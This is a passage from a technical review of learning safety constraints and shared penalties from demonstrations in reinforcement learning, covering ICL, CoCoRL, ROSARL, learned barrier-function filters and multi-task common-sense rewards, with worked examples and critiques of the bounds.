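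Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as too strong a goal anyway, because an agent needs correct costs only where its rewards may lead it. Their other result assumes that the known tasks and the new task come at random from the same distribution. For each candidate constraint, they consider the average gap in cost between the trained policy and the demonstrator over all possible tasks. To estimate this gap within ε for all |F| candidates at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of known tasks must be at least of order

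log(|F|/δ) (2T)²/ε²

With 1,000 candidate constraints, δ = 0.05 and an error of a tenth of the range 2T, this is about 990 tasks (9.9 × 100), up to a constant factor. The inequality in the proof gives about 530. Raising the number of candidates from a thousand to a million requires only 1.7 times as many tasks, but halving the error requires four times as many.

The theorem built on this estimate covers new tasks on average. It assumes that the demonstrators respect the true constraint on average and that at least one policy has a cost of zero or less under each candidate constraint. The agent can then use a limit of zero on a new task, which has no demonstration to set the limit. With ε measured per step, the agent's expected cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most ε̄T + 3εT, and its expected reward falls short by at most 2εT.

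These bounds are loose. An error of a tenth of the range is 0.2 per step, so in episodes of 1,000 steps the theorem allows 600 more units of cost than the demonstrator, plus the regret term, and 400 less reward. The paper's own multi-task experiment had ten tasks, for which even the more favourable inequality guarantees only an error within 73% of the range. If the method works with ten tasks, the maze and its goals must be much easier than the worst case.

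### Speed and position limits for a simulated ant

The single-task experiments used the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving in the positive x direction. One constraint limited its speed to 0.75. The other, 0.5x − y ≤ 0, kept it on one side of a slanting line, so it couldn't run straight ahead. Kim and colleagues trained an expert under each true constraint and recorded 20 runs. They then learned the constraint as a linear function of the ant's speed or position, which let them compare it with the true constraint.

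They also tried an adapted version of Chou and colleagues' method. It collects higher-reward behaviour once, using reinforcement learning that favours varied actions, and fits the constraint to that behaviour. The table shows averages over three runs. Return and cost are relative to the expert, so a good policy has a positive return and a cost of zero or less.

| Constraint | Method | Error in the constraint | Return | Cost |
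|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | ICL, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position | ICL, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | ICL, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed | ICL, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

After ten rounds, ICL had found both constraints almost exactly, though on the speed task the trained ant still had a somewhat higher cost than the expert. The comparison is good evidence for repeating the search after each new constraint. It is weaker evidence about the original 2018 method, because the adapted version replaced both the random search through paths and the integer program.

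In another test, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the expert's actions. The learned constraints were no longer exact, but the trained ants got more reward than the noisy experts and were just as safe, as the theorem predicts.

The cost limit is the cost the expert incurs under the current constraint. Early in training, when the constraint is still poor, this limit can be so low that the agent learns nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore had to loosen the limit at first and tighten it gradually. They also found it crucial to give the agent the current value of the constraint as an extra input.

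### Ten goals in one maze

For the multi-task experiment, Kim and colleagues put the ant in a maze. It could walk through the walls, but each step inside one incurred a cost of 1. Each of the ten tasks had its goal in a different cell of the rightmost column, and the ant started in the top left or bottom left. The reward grew as the ant got closer to the goal, so an agent that ignored the walls would head straight for it. The algorithm received demonstrations of all ten tasks but no information about the walls.

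A planner found a route on a 10-by-10 grid, and ready-made controllers moved the ant up, down, left or right, so the agents didn't have to learn to walk again for each goal.

After one round, the trained policies matched the experts' reward and violations on all ten tasks. The learned constraint grew closer to the real maze over further rounds, although some errors remained. Matching the experts on known tasks therefore appears to be an easier test than finding the walls.

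A constraint learned from one task contained enough nonexistent walls to stop an agent from completing more than half of the ten tasks. Kim and colleagues then learned ten constraints, one per task, and combined them by taking either the average or the maximum in each cell. Neither method produced a usable map. They judged the maps by looking at pictures of the maze and didn't report how many cells were wrong.

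The working version is also simpler than the algorithm in the theory. A neural network with outputs between 0 and 1 learns to give high values to states from the agents' runs, labelled 1, and low values to states from the demonstrations, labelled −1. If a share p of the data in a cell comes from the agents, the output with the smallest squared error is 2p − 1, or 0 if that is negative. A cell counts as a wall if its average output is above 0.5, so the agents have to supply more than three quarters of the visits. A demonstration therefore no longer proves that a cell is safe. The network may still mark a corridor as a wall if the experts use it rarely and the agents use it often.

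The ten goals help because they send the demonstrators to different places, which varied preferences alone may not do. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), which drops the assumption that rewards are known. Their algorithm sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups, infers each group's preferences, and adds a shared prohibition whenever doing so makes all the demonstrations sufficiently more probable. On a small grid, one group of simulated experts liked grass and the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water.

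The algorithm found most of the water but also marked some dry cells that nobody had visited as water. Giving each group its own preferences, instead of assuming the same preferences for everyone, only lowered the false positive rate from 2.2% to 2.1%. Both groups walked from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the second group had little reason to explore the rest of the grid.

### Why separate constraints are hard to combine

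Learning constraints separately and combining them afterwards can go wrong, as in the four-column room. Suppose we learn one constraint from each of the room's two tasks and leave the cost at zero wherever neither the agent nor the person has been. In the first task, the agent cuts through both suspect cells and the person avoids them, so each cell gets a cost of 1. In the second task, the agent and the person both walk straight down the second column, so the constraint is zero everywhere.

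| | Suspect cell in column 2 (safe) | Suspect cell in column 3 (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint from the first task | 1 | 1 |
| Constraint from the second task | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Learned from both tasks together | 0 | 1 |

In the second task, the cell in column 2 has a cost of zero because a person walked through it, while the cell in column 3 has a cost of zero because nobody had any reason to go there. Once the demonstrations are gone, no formula applied to the two numbers can separate the cells. Joint learning still uses the demonstrations, so the walk down column 2 can correct what the first task suggested.

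With ten tasks, the maximum keeps every task's false walls. The average keeps a false wall if it appears in enough of the tasks' constraints, which is likely in a corridor that only one or two demonstrators used. The minimum, which Kim and colleagues didn't test, would treat a cell as safe if any single constraint rates it as safe, even if the cell is a real wall that one of the agents never tried to cross.

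The 2019 agreement score also combines judgements afterwards, and for ordinary ratings it is little more than an average. It has an advantage when the known tasks are fully solved, because each Q-function then gives every action a value. An undesirability near zero therefore means that the action is almost as good as the best one for that task, rather than that nobody tried it. If the Q-functions come from demonstrations, each has gaps where its demonstrator never went, and averaging them would cause the same problem as averaging constraints. It would be safer to infer the rewards jointly, or at least to record how much evidence supports each rating.

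### Harm while learning the constraint and the new task

Kim and colleagues report violations only by trained policies. They don't count the harm done during training, which can be considerable because the agents discover forbidden behaviour by doing it. With their settings for the position constraint, ICL takes ten million training steps (ten rounds of 50 training periods, each with 20,000 steps). In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) cite the method as one whose exploration can be costly or unsafe where safety is critical.

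Zhang and colleagues first learn a model of the local dynamics from safe demonstrations. They then use it to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treat that behaviour as evidence of what is forbidden. Because the behaviour is generated in the model, no robot has to carry it out. In simulated control tasks, their method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that learn from recorded data, including some that need recordings of unsafe behaviour. But the model is reliable only near the demonstrations, so it provides little information about places far from them.

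Once ICL has learned a constraint, the agent still has to learn the new task. Kim and colleagues include no new task in their experiments, since the algorithm sees demonstrations of all ten goals. In their theory, the agent uses the λ loop again, starting with λ = 0, so it would at first ignore even a perfect constraint, as it did in the first three rounds in the slippery room. It could start with a high weight instead, or use the constraint to block exploratory actions, as Karimpanal and colleagues did with their prior. Either way, false walls would do more harm, because the agent would obey them from the first step.

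*DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) lets the user adjust how strict the constraint is. It uses demonstrations of several tasks to learn a distribution for the probability that a run is safe, instead of a single estimate. At a risk level of 1, the constraint uses the average of this distribution. At 0.1, which a more cautious user would choose, it uses the average of the lowest tenth. For example, if the distribution gives a 90% chance that the probability is 0.9 and a 10% chance that it is 0.2, the constraint uses 0.83 at risk level 1 and 0.2 at risk level 0.1.

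While learning the constraint, DIAL also rewards its agent for visiting varied states within the permitted risk, and this exploratory policy becomes the starting point for the new task. Yoo and Seo report that DIAL was safer and succeeded more often than the methods they compared it with. However, they choose the risk level for the new task by trying several values, and a level that is too lax can cause harm during the trial.

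### A safety filter from the learned constraint

A constraint can also correct actions before the agent carries them out. In October 2025, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, used a variant of multi-task ICL to build such a filter. A control barrier function B gives each state x a number that is zero or more in a region where the system can stay safe forever. The filter takes the action proposed by an ordinary controller and changes it as little as possible so that

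dB/dt + αB(x) ≥ 0

B may therefore fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Suppose B is a robot's distance from an obstacle in metres and α is 1 per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is two metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away, and it has to stop when the distance reaches zero. The filter needs no penalty weight and works from the first step, but it requires a model of the dynamics.

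Designing B by hand requires knowing which states to avoid. Yang and Sibai learn this from demonstrations and a controller that pursues the same goal without regard for safety. Each round has three stages:

1. They run the controller without a filter, label the states it visits with the current constraint, and train a neural network for B on these labels.
2. They run the controller again with B as a filter.
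3. They retrain the constraint to tell the filtered runs from the demonstrations.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that the constraint ICL would ideally learn covers both harmful states and the states from which harm has become unavoidable, which a filter needs to identify.

They tested the filter in four simulations and compared it with one trained on true safety labels.

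| Simulation | Collisions, learned labels | Success, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a plane with a round obstacle | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car with fixed speed | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

Two earlier methods learn filters from demonstrations without comparing the demonstrations with what a controller would have done. One, ROCBF, treats states at the border of the demonstrated region as unsafe. It had no collisions with the round obstacle, but the robot reached its goal in only 9.8% of runs. With the car, it collided in 69% of runs. Knowing what the controller would have done helps to separate dangerous states from safe states that happen to be at the border.

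The quadrotor's collision rate is too high for real use. Part of it came from a shortcut. Yang and Sibai trained B only in the last round, and in earlier rounds they searched a grid of possible actions for a safe one. Without the shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3% and success rose to 87.6%, but training took about 25% longer. The results also depend heavily on the threshold above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used values between 0.3 and 0.6 and recommend searching for a good one on validation data, which requires a way to tell whether the filter prevents harm.

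For several tasks, the paper proposes running a separate controller for each and training one constraint and one barrier function on all the runs, but it doesn't test this in a separate experiment. The closest test is the robot on the plane, whose goal changed between demonstrations. The goals always lay roughly opposite the starting point, so the demonstrations clustered around the obstacle in the middle. The learned constraint marked the obstacle as unsafe, but also the empty space further out.

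## 2023–2026: when one fixed penalty cannot fit every task

Kim and colleagues learn one constraint for all tasks but give each task its own penalty weight. Karimpanal and colleagues used a simpler method in 2019, learning a penalty of fixed size and adding it to the reward of any new task. Lindner and colleagues proved that a fixed penalty that fits all the known tasks may not exist, even if the learner knows their rewards. This problem arises when a rule limits how often something may happen, but not when the rule is an absolute ban.

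### Driving fast half the time

Suppose a car chooses at every step between driving fast and driving slowly, and the choice doesn't affect later steps. It may drive fast on at most half the steps, on average. Driving slowly gives a reward of 0. Driving fast gives a reward of 1 in the first task, an ordinary errand, and 10 in the second, an urgent one. The best permitted policy in both tasks is to drive fast half the time, so a demonstrator who follows the rule behaves the same way in each.

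IRL would look for a reward that makes this behaviour optimal. As with the delivery robot's fast and slow routes, a mixture is optimal only if both choices give the same reward, and then always driving fast is optimal too. More demonstrations don't help, because a reward that is equal for fast and slow driving correctly solves the IRL problem.

Lindner and colleagues proved this with a single state and two actions, each of which the agent may take at most half the time. Only an even mixture is safe, but every reward that IRL can return also makes it optimal to take the same action every time. An agent can still happen to pick the safe policy. For example, an agent whose probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its reward would take two equally rewarded actions equally often.

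Such an agent still fails when the reward changes. Suppose the learner knows the reward for fast driving on both errands and looks for a single penalty, applied at every fast step, that explains the demonstrations.

| Penalty per fast step | Best policy, ordinary errand | Best policy, urgent errand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always fast | Always fast |
| 1 | Any mixture | Always fast |
| 5.5 | Always slow | Always fast |
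| 10 | Always slow | Any mixture |
| 11 | Always slow | Always slow |

To exactly cancel the advantage of driving fast, the penalty must be 1 on the ordinary errand and 10 on the urgent one. The average, 5.5, is too strict on the ordinary errand and too weak on the urgent one. Having the agent choose randomly, with exponentially higher probability for better actions, doesn't solve this. It would drive fast 99.99% of the time on the urgent errand with a penalty of 1, and 0.01% of the time on the ordinary errand with a penalty of 10.

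Not every pair of tasks conflicts. If the reward for fast driving were 1 on both errands, a penalty of 1 would explain both demonstrations, although "always fast" would still be one of the optimal policies.

### Why a ban is easier

If the car may never drive fast, any penalty above 10, whether 11 or 1,000, makes slow driving the only optimal policy on both errands. The penalty no longer has to balance two actions exactly, so different tasks can share it. It only has to exceed any reward a task might give for breaking the rule, which is hard to know in advance. If a third errand gave a reward of 20 for driving fast, a penalty of 11 would be too small.

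Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a penalty that is large enough for every task in an environment, given the range of possible rewards. They consider tasks without discounting that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. A policy counts as safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible from every state. Their Minmax penalty, which replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state, is

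min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to an ending, over all starting states and all deterministic policies that are sure to reach one. C, the controllability, is based on how much the probability of a safe ending differs between two policies. Each pair of policies is compared from the state where this difference is largest, and C is the smallest result over all pairs. Pairs of equally safe policies must be excluded, because otherwise C would be zero in any maze with two safe routes. C is 1 if actions always have the intended effect and approaches 0 as chance increasingly determines the outcome.

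The formula weighs the most an agent could gain from recklessness against the extra risk it would take. Over D steps, the returns of two policies differ by at most (R_max − R_min) × D. If the reckless policy raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least C, a penalty larger than (R_max − R_min) × D / C always outweighs the gain.

Suppose the centre cell of the three-by-three room is a hole that ends the episode, and the goal is in the middle of the right side. The lowest reward is −1, for hitting a wall, and the highest is 1, for reaching the goal. The longest route starts in the top right corner and goes the long way round the room, which takes seven moves. With C = 1, the penalty is (−1 − 1) × 7 = −14. If unreliable moves lowered C to 0.1, the penalty would be −140.

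For this goal, a penalty of −14 is far larger than necessary. From the cell furthest from the goal, going round the hole earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 without discounting, so the agent would avoid the hole even if falling in earned 0.5. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe in every task, but this room is a counterexample. Their theorem is still useful because any larger penalty does make the optimal policy safe in every task within the reward range.

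An agent can't calculate D and C before it has explored, so it keeps track of the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far. The penalty is the lowest value minus the highest, or the lowest reward if that is lower. Both estimates start at zero, so the first few accidents are penalized only lightly. An agent that had already estimated the penalty on known tasks could avoid these light early penalties.

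In a grid with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time, small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty was a good compromise. Nangue Tasse and colleagues then made a Safety Gym task harder by ending the episode at any collision. Over ten runs, the agent with the estimated penalty failed far less often than agents trained with TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or with two constrained algorithms with a cost limit of zero. Its return was lower, partly because the task rewards movement towards the goal and the safer agent took detours.

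The method covers only harm that ends the episode, and it treats all harm as equally bad, whether the agent breaks a vase or hits a baby. It also needs to know which states are unsafe. If a learned ban wrongly includes a safe cell, a penalty of −14 makes the agent avoid that cell almost no matter how much reward it loses by doing so.

### Sharing the constraint but not its weight

Kim and colleagues replied in a footnote that the result about shared penalties doesn't apply to their method, because each task has its own weight.

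For the car, the shared constraint could assign a cost of 0.5 to each fast step and −0.5 to each slow one. Keeping the average cost at or below zero then means driving fast at most half the time on any errand. With penalty weight λ, a fast step on the urgent errand is worth 10 − 0.5λ and a slow one is worth 0.5λ, so the two are equal at λ = 10. On the ordinary errand, they are equal at λ = 1.

The training loop also deals with the problem that "always fast" ties for best. Suppose λ starts at zero and changes after each round by the car's average cost per step. On the urgent errand, the car always drives fast for the first 20 rounds, while λ rises from 0 to 10. The car then alternates between slow and fast rounds. No single round produces the half-and-half policy, but the algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from all the rounds. The car therefore drives fast 60% of the time if training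 stops after 100 rounds, and 51% after 1,000.

Each trip is then entirely fast or entirely slow, and the rule holds only on average over many trips. That satisfies a limit on expected cost, but not someone who wanted the rule to hold within every trip.

On a new task, the agent needs to know the reward and has to find the penalty weight λ again, and it breaks the rule while λ is too low. If the reward for fast driving is 100, the car breaks the rule for 200 rounds instead of 20. A fixed penalty doesn't require this search, but it may be too large or too small.

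Kim and colleagues' maze experiment doesn't show how much the separate weights matter, because its rule was to stay out of the walls, and one large penalty could have enforced that for all ten goals.

The weight λ can be unnecessary if the task never changes. In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth proved in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm can drop λ if it may multiply any candidate cost by any positive number. It then learns a cost of 10 instead of a cost of 1 and a weight of 10. This turns constraint learning into ordinary IRL with a known reward added, which is easier to train. On simulated control tasks, their version matched or beat earlier constraint-learning methods. However, the learned cost then includes a weight that is right for only one task, so moving it from the ordinary errand to the urgent one makes the car drive fast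 all the time.

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) mathematically compared learning a constraint with learning a fixed penalty, which they call a reward correction. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed to learn a constraint is 1/(1 − γ)² times the bound for a correction, or 400 times for γ = 0.95. Constraint learning needs more data because it has to estimate which actions would have earned more reward than the expert's.

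In return, a learned constraint transfers more safely. Yue and colleagues proved that a change in rewards can cancel a correction, as it does for the car, but a learned cost still protects the agent in regions that are dangerous in both the old and new environments. The factor of 400 is the ratio of two upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller.

### Staying within mixtures of safe behaviour

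Lindner and colleagues proposed a method that needs neither the demonstrators' rewards nor a penalty. They call it CoCoRL, short for Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning. It describes each policy by its feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of features such as speeding or driving too close to another car. It then works as follows:

1. Calculate or estimate the feature expectations of each demonstrated policy, and treat them as a point in space.
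2. Take the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. It consists of every weighted average of the points.
3. Turn each flat side of the hull into a cost with a limit, and use an ordinary constrained algorithm to find the best policy for the new reward within these limits.

The safety guarantee follows from averaging. If every cost is a weighted sum of features, a policy whose feature expectations are halfway between those of two others also has a cost halfway between theirs. If both of the others stay within every limit, so does the one in between. Every policy in the hull is therefore safe if the features capture everything that matters for safety and the demonstrations are safe, even if the demonstrators are bad at their tasks.

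Suppose one driver speeds on half the steps and never tailgates, another tailgates on 20% of the steps and never speeds, and a third does neither. A policy that speeds 20% of the time and tailgates 10% of the time is in the hull, because it equals a mix of 40% of the first driver, 50% of the second and 10% of the third. A policy that speeds 40% of the time and tailgates 10% of the time is outside. Separate limits of 50% on speeding and 20% on tailgating would allow it, but the demonstrations also fit a rule that forbids it by permitting less tailgating as speeding increases. Lindner and colleagues proved that no method can safely allow policies outside the hull without further assumptions, because for each such policy, some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations and forbids it.

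This caution can be excessive. If the only demonstrations come from the two errands, both drivers go fast exactly half the time and the hull is a single point. The agent would then have to drive fast half the time even on an errand that rewards slow driving. Adding one demonstration of a driver who never goes fast would extend the hull to include driving fast anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time.

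If the demonstrators are also optimal and their rewards are weighted sums of the features, the data can show that some policies are definitely unsafe. Suppose a driver goes fast exactly half the time, although going slowly all the time was also allowed. Unless the driver is indifferent to speed, a case the theorem excludes, the driver's reward must favour going fast. Going fast more often would then have earned more reward, so anything above 50% must break a rule.

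### How many demonstrations CoCoRL needs

The true set of safe policies is also a region with flat sides, and for rewards of this kind, some corner of it is always optimal. CoCoRL therefore loses nothing on a new task once the demonstrations include the best corner for it. Assume that the demonstrators are optimal and that old and new rewards come from the same distribution. If the safe set has at most N corners, the probability of getting less than the best safe return is at most δ after

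log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

demonstrations. For δ = 0.05, that is about 1,060 demonstrations with 10 corners and 15,200 with 100. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Lindner and colleagues also proved convergence for imperfect demonstrators, who choose better policies with exponentially higher probability, but their bound has little practical value. With four features, γ = 0.9 and a moderate preference for better policies, it requires about 10¹⁸ demonstrations.

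Each demonstrated policy also needs enough recorded runs to estimate its feature expectations. With four features, four constraints, 200 policies and γ = 0.9, the published worst-case formula requires 194 runs per policy to keep the excess cost within a tenth of the largest possible total, with 95% confidence. The proof omits a square when applying a standard inequality, and correcting this raises the number to about 7,700.

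### Can it do anything new?

Kim and colleagues objected that CoCoRL makes the agent replay what experts have already done, so it can't generalise meaningfully and may perform very badly on a new task. Whether they are right depends on the features.

The objection is correct if there is a separate feature for every action in every state, because the hull then contains only mixtures of the demonstrated policies. When the new reward is a weighted sum of the features, no mixture earns more than the best policy in it, so CoCoRL can do no better than copy the most suitable demonstration.

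With only a few features, many policies have the same feature expectations. A car that turns left and a car that drives straight on may speed equally often and keep the same distance from others. If the features record only speeding and distance, CoCoRL allows the straight route even though nobody demonstrated it. If another feature records whether the car went straight on, that feature is zero in every demonstration, so the hull excludes the straight route. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which features could matter for safety.

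### Tests on grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three ways of using IRL, all of which add what they learned to the reward of the new task:

- **Average IRL** infers a separate reward from each demonstration and takes the average.
- **Shared Reward IRL** infers a reward for each demonstrator and a penalty common to all of them at the same time.
- **Known Reward IRL** receives the demonstrators' true rewards and infers only the common penalty.

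Average IRL relies on the demonstrators' goals cancelling out, so that only the shared prohibition remains. On the two errands, however, IRL infers from each demonstration that fast and slow driving are equally good, so the average of these rewards contains no penalty for speed. Known Reward IRL has to use one penalty for both errands, but one requires a penalty of 1 and the other 10.

The first experiments used 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them. Goals, costs and limits were random, and each result is an average over 100 random seeds. CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and its return approached the best safe return with more demonstrations. The IRL methods came closest to safe behaviour when the goals stayed the same, but still broke many constraints. Known Reward IRL earned a lot of reward but was unsafe, despite having information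 that the others lacked. With enough demonstrations and unchanged goals, the other two IRL methods became safe in one of the analyses, but then earned less than the best safe policy.

These grids are a hard test for fixed penalties because most of their rules are limits rather than bans. The results also support Kim and colleagues' objection. An idealised imitator, which stores the demonstrated policies and uses the best one for each new reward, performed identically to CoCoRL when the goals moved but the grid stayed the same.

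CoCoRL's advantage over imitation is clearer in the driving simulation, where a car turns left, turns right or goes straight at a four-way intersection. The rules allow speeding in at most 20% of steps, driving too close to other vehicles in 20%, leaving the road in 10% and collisions in 5%. Simulated drivers with different routes and preferences supplied the demonstrations, and Lindner and colleagues ran each test with five random seeds.

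With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL earned high returns and remained safe, even when all the demonstrators turned left or right and the new task was to go straight on. The imitator did much worse on that task because it had no demonstrations of going straight. For this result, Lindner and colleagues gave CoCoRL only the four features that record undesirable events, not those for the route. They wrote that the method also works with all the features but then needs more, and more varied, demonstrations.

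The car was safe partly because it sometimes stood still. The training algorithm searched largely at random and sometimes found no policy in the hull, particularly when the hull was small. The car then used a default controller that waits before the intersection and earns no reward. Every policy that the search did find in the hull was safe.

The IRL methods earned reasonable returns and usually avoided crashes, since crashes also reduced their reward. But they ignored the speed limit and the distance rule when these conflicted with the task. Violations became much more frequent when the learned penalty was applied to the new route. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the penalty was no longer the right size, as happens with the car on the urgent errand.

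The imitator also became unsafe when the grid's dynamics changed and when the other drivers became more aggressive. CoCoRL stayed safe in both tests, although its safety guarantee assumes that the dynamics don't change.

### Bans shared by people with different preferences

Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (Shah and colleagues, May 2026) also infers what each demonstrator wants, which CoCoRL does not. It combines two earlier methods. Like the 2011 algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, it alternates between estimating which type of demonstrator produced each demonstration and refitting each type's preferences. After each refit, it adds shared prohibitions one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry did, choosing among the cells that no demonstrator visited. It stops adding them when the next one would raise the average log-probability per demonstration by no more than a threshold.

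Suppose some hikers like grass and others like rocks. Without prohibitions, the model assigns each hiker a probability of 0.5 for the preferred path, 0.1 for the other group's path, 0.3 for a shortcut through water and 0.1 for a dry path through the woods. Nobody takes the last two. Forbidding the water multiplies the probability of every demonstrated path by 1/0.7, which adds 0.36 to its logarithm. Forbidding the woods as well adds another 0.15. The algorithm forbids both at a threshold of 0.05, which Shah and colleagues used in one of their tests, but would forbid only the water at 0.2.

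In the experiment with grass, rocks and water, each of the two types of expert supplied ten demonstrations. The algorithm inferred their preferences correctly, but it also attributed a dislike of water to both types, although water was already forbidden. The same avoidance can therefore be explained by a preference, a prohibition or both, which makes it hard to tell a rule from a widely shared preference.

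On a 5-by-5 grid, the new algorithm inferred the constraint with a mean squared error of 0.027. If each cell is either forbidden or allowed, that is less than one wrong cell on average. A later version of Scobee and Sastry's method had an error of 0.25, or about six cells, but took less than half as long. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* had an error of 0.36 and took about 13 times as long.

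Separating the preferences seems to explain little of this improvement. When Shah and colleagues assumed a single type of demonstrator and changed nothing else, the error averaged 0.0267 over 50 sets of demonstrations, compared with 0.0233 for two types. The errors varied by more than 0.03 between sets. Assuming two types raised the share of forbidden cells found from 93.5% to 95.5%. Neither version knew the rewards in advance, so most of the advantage over the earlier methods may come from learning a reward that fits the demonstrations.

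The method considers only absolute bans, so it has no penalty to scale and avoids the conflict between the two errands. For the same reason, it can't learn the car's rule. Demonstrators drive fast half the time, so the algorithm never considers banning fast driving and would attribute their slower driving to preference. Zhang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also look for a constraint that must hold at every step, and their main method still requires a known reward. Users of the new algorithm must also specify the number of types in advance, and Shah and colleagues warn that a wrong number can merge different preferences or split one into several.

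## 2024–2026: learning the shared part as a reward instead of a prohibition

In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) learn the shared part of several tasks as a reward, which can make an action anything from slightly undesirable to very bad. They use a reward because a constraint can ban an action or limit it, but can't express that less is better. For example, someone cleaning a kitchen needs to run the tap to wash up, but leaving it on wastes water.

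### A small price instead of a ban

Like Amin and colleagues in 2017, they split the reward of each task t into a known part and an unknown part that is the same in every task:

r_t = r̄_t + r_CS

The known part r̄_t defines the goal and should be fairly easy to write. For a robot that mops floors, a camera could check whether the floor is clean. The unknown part, the "common-sense reward" r_CS, covers everything else, such as handling delicate objects with care, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors.

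Glazer and colleagues describe a ban as a reward of minus infinity for everything forbidden and zero for everything else. Such a reward can't represent a penalty on energy use, because a robot has to use some energy but shouldn't waste it.

The argument is weaker against constraints with a limit, which let the robot use some energy but don't encourage it to stay well below the limit. A graded penalty does, but a high enough task reward can outweigh it, which is reasonable for electricity but not for hitting a person. The common-sense reward also has the same fixed size for every task, whereas Kim and colleagues use a separate weight for each.

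### One discriminator for all tasks

The method builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains two networks against each other. One is a policy that learns to imitate the demonstrator. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given step came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. For task t, the discriminator is

D_t = e^(f + r̄_t) / (e^(f + r̄_t) + π_t(a|s))

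Here π_t(a|s) is the probability that the policy for task t takes action a in state s, and f is the learned common-sense reward, which depends on the state, the action and the next state. Each task has its own policy, but all tasks share one network for f.

Suppose a robot carries a plate either slowly or quickly, in a single step, and the task reward is the same for both. The demonstrator goes slowly 90% of the time and the untrained policy 50% of the time. The most accurate discriminator puts the probability that a step came from the demonstrator at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 for a slow step and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 for a fast one. These probabilities require f = log 0.9 = −0.11 for slow and f = log 0.1 = −2.30 for fast, so f is 2.2 lower for going fast.

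In a second, urgent task, a fast step earns an extra reward of 1. A demonstrator with the same common sense now goes fast 23% of the time. An observer who didn't know about the extra reward would conclude that going fast is worse by only 1.2. Because the formula includes r̄_t, the difference in f is again 2.2.

However, both values of f are 0.16 lower than in the first task. This offset reflects the value of the starting state, which is higher in the urgent task. In general, if the policy visits the same states as a demonstrator who chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, the ideal f for task t is

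r_CS + γV_t(s′) − V_t(s)

where V_t is the value of a state in that task. The last two terms are potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the best behaviour. With a single task, f can absorb all of it. With several tasks, the same network has to fit different values, so it can absorb only what they have in common. The formula has no separate term for the rest, which makes the shared f a compromise.

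Training repeats two stages for each task in turn:

1. The algorithm runs the current policy and adjusts f so that D_t rises on demonstrated steps and falls on the policy's own. It does this 10 times.
2. It runs the policy again and improves it on the reward r̄_t + αf, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. It does this 20 times.

When Glazer and colleagues used f at full strength from the start, the policies did worse on their main tasks, probably because f starts out random. They therefore made f's influence grow as the policy gets better at the task, by setting its weight α to r̄_t/R_max, where task rewards range from 0 to R_max. If R_max is 10, f counts for 10% on a step with a task reward of 1 and 90% on a step with a reward of 9.

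This weighting applies only while the algorithm is learning f. A new agent receives r̄_t + f from its first step. During that learning, the weighting would be awkward for a safety penalty, because it depends on the current step and not on the stage of training. A robot that broke a plate before making any progress would receive no penalty.

### Training a new agent on the learned reward

IRL researchers often judge a method by the performance of the policy trained alongside the reward. Glazer and colleagues instead froze f and used it to train a new agent from scratch. A shared penalty has to pass this test, which Gleave and Habryka's learned rewards usually failed in 2018.

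Glazer and colleagues used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. Its rewards cover only the tasks, so they wrote two common-sense rewards by hand, neither of which concerns harm. One is highest when the gripper moves at a speed of 0.8. The other is highest when the absolute values of the action's components add up to 3. They chose simple rewards that don't depend on the task, so that any failure to transfer would be hard to blame on the reward itself.

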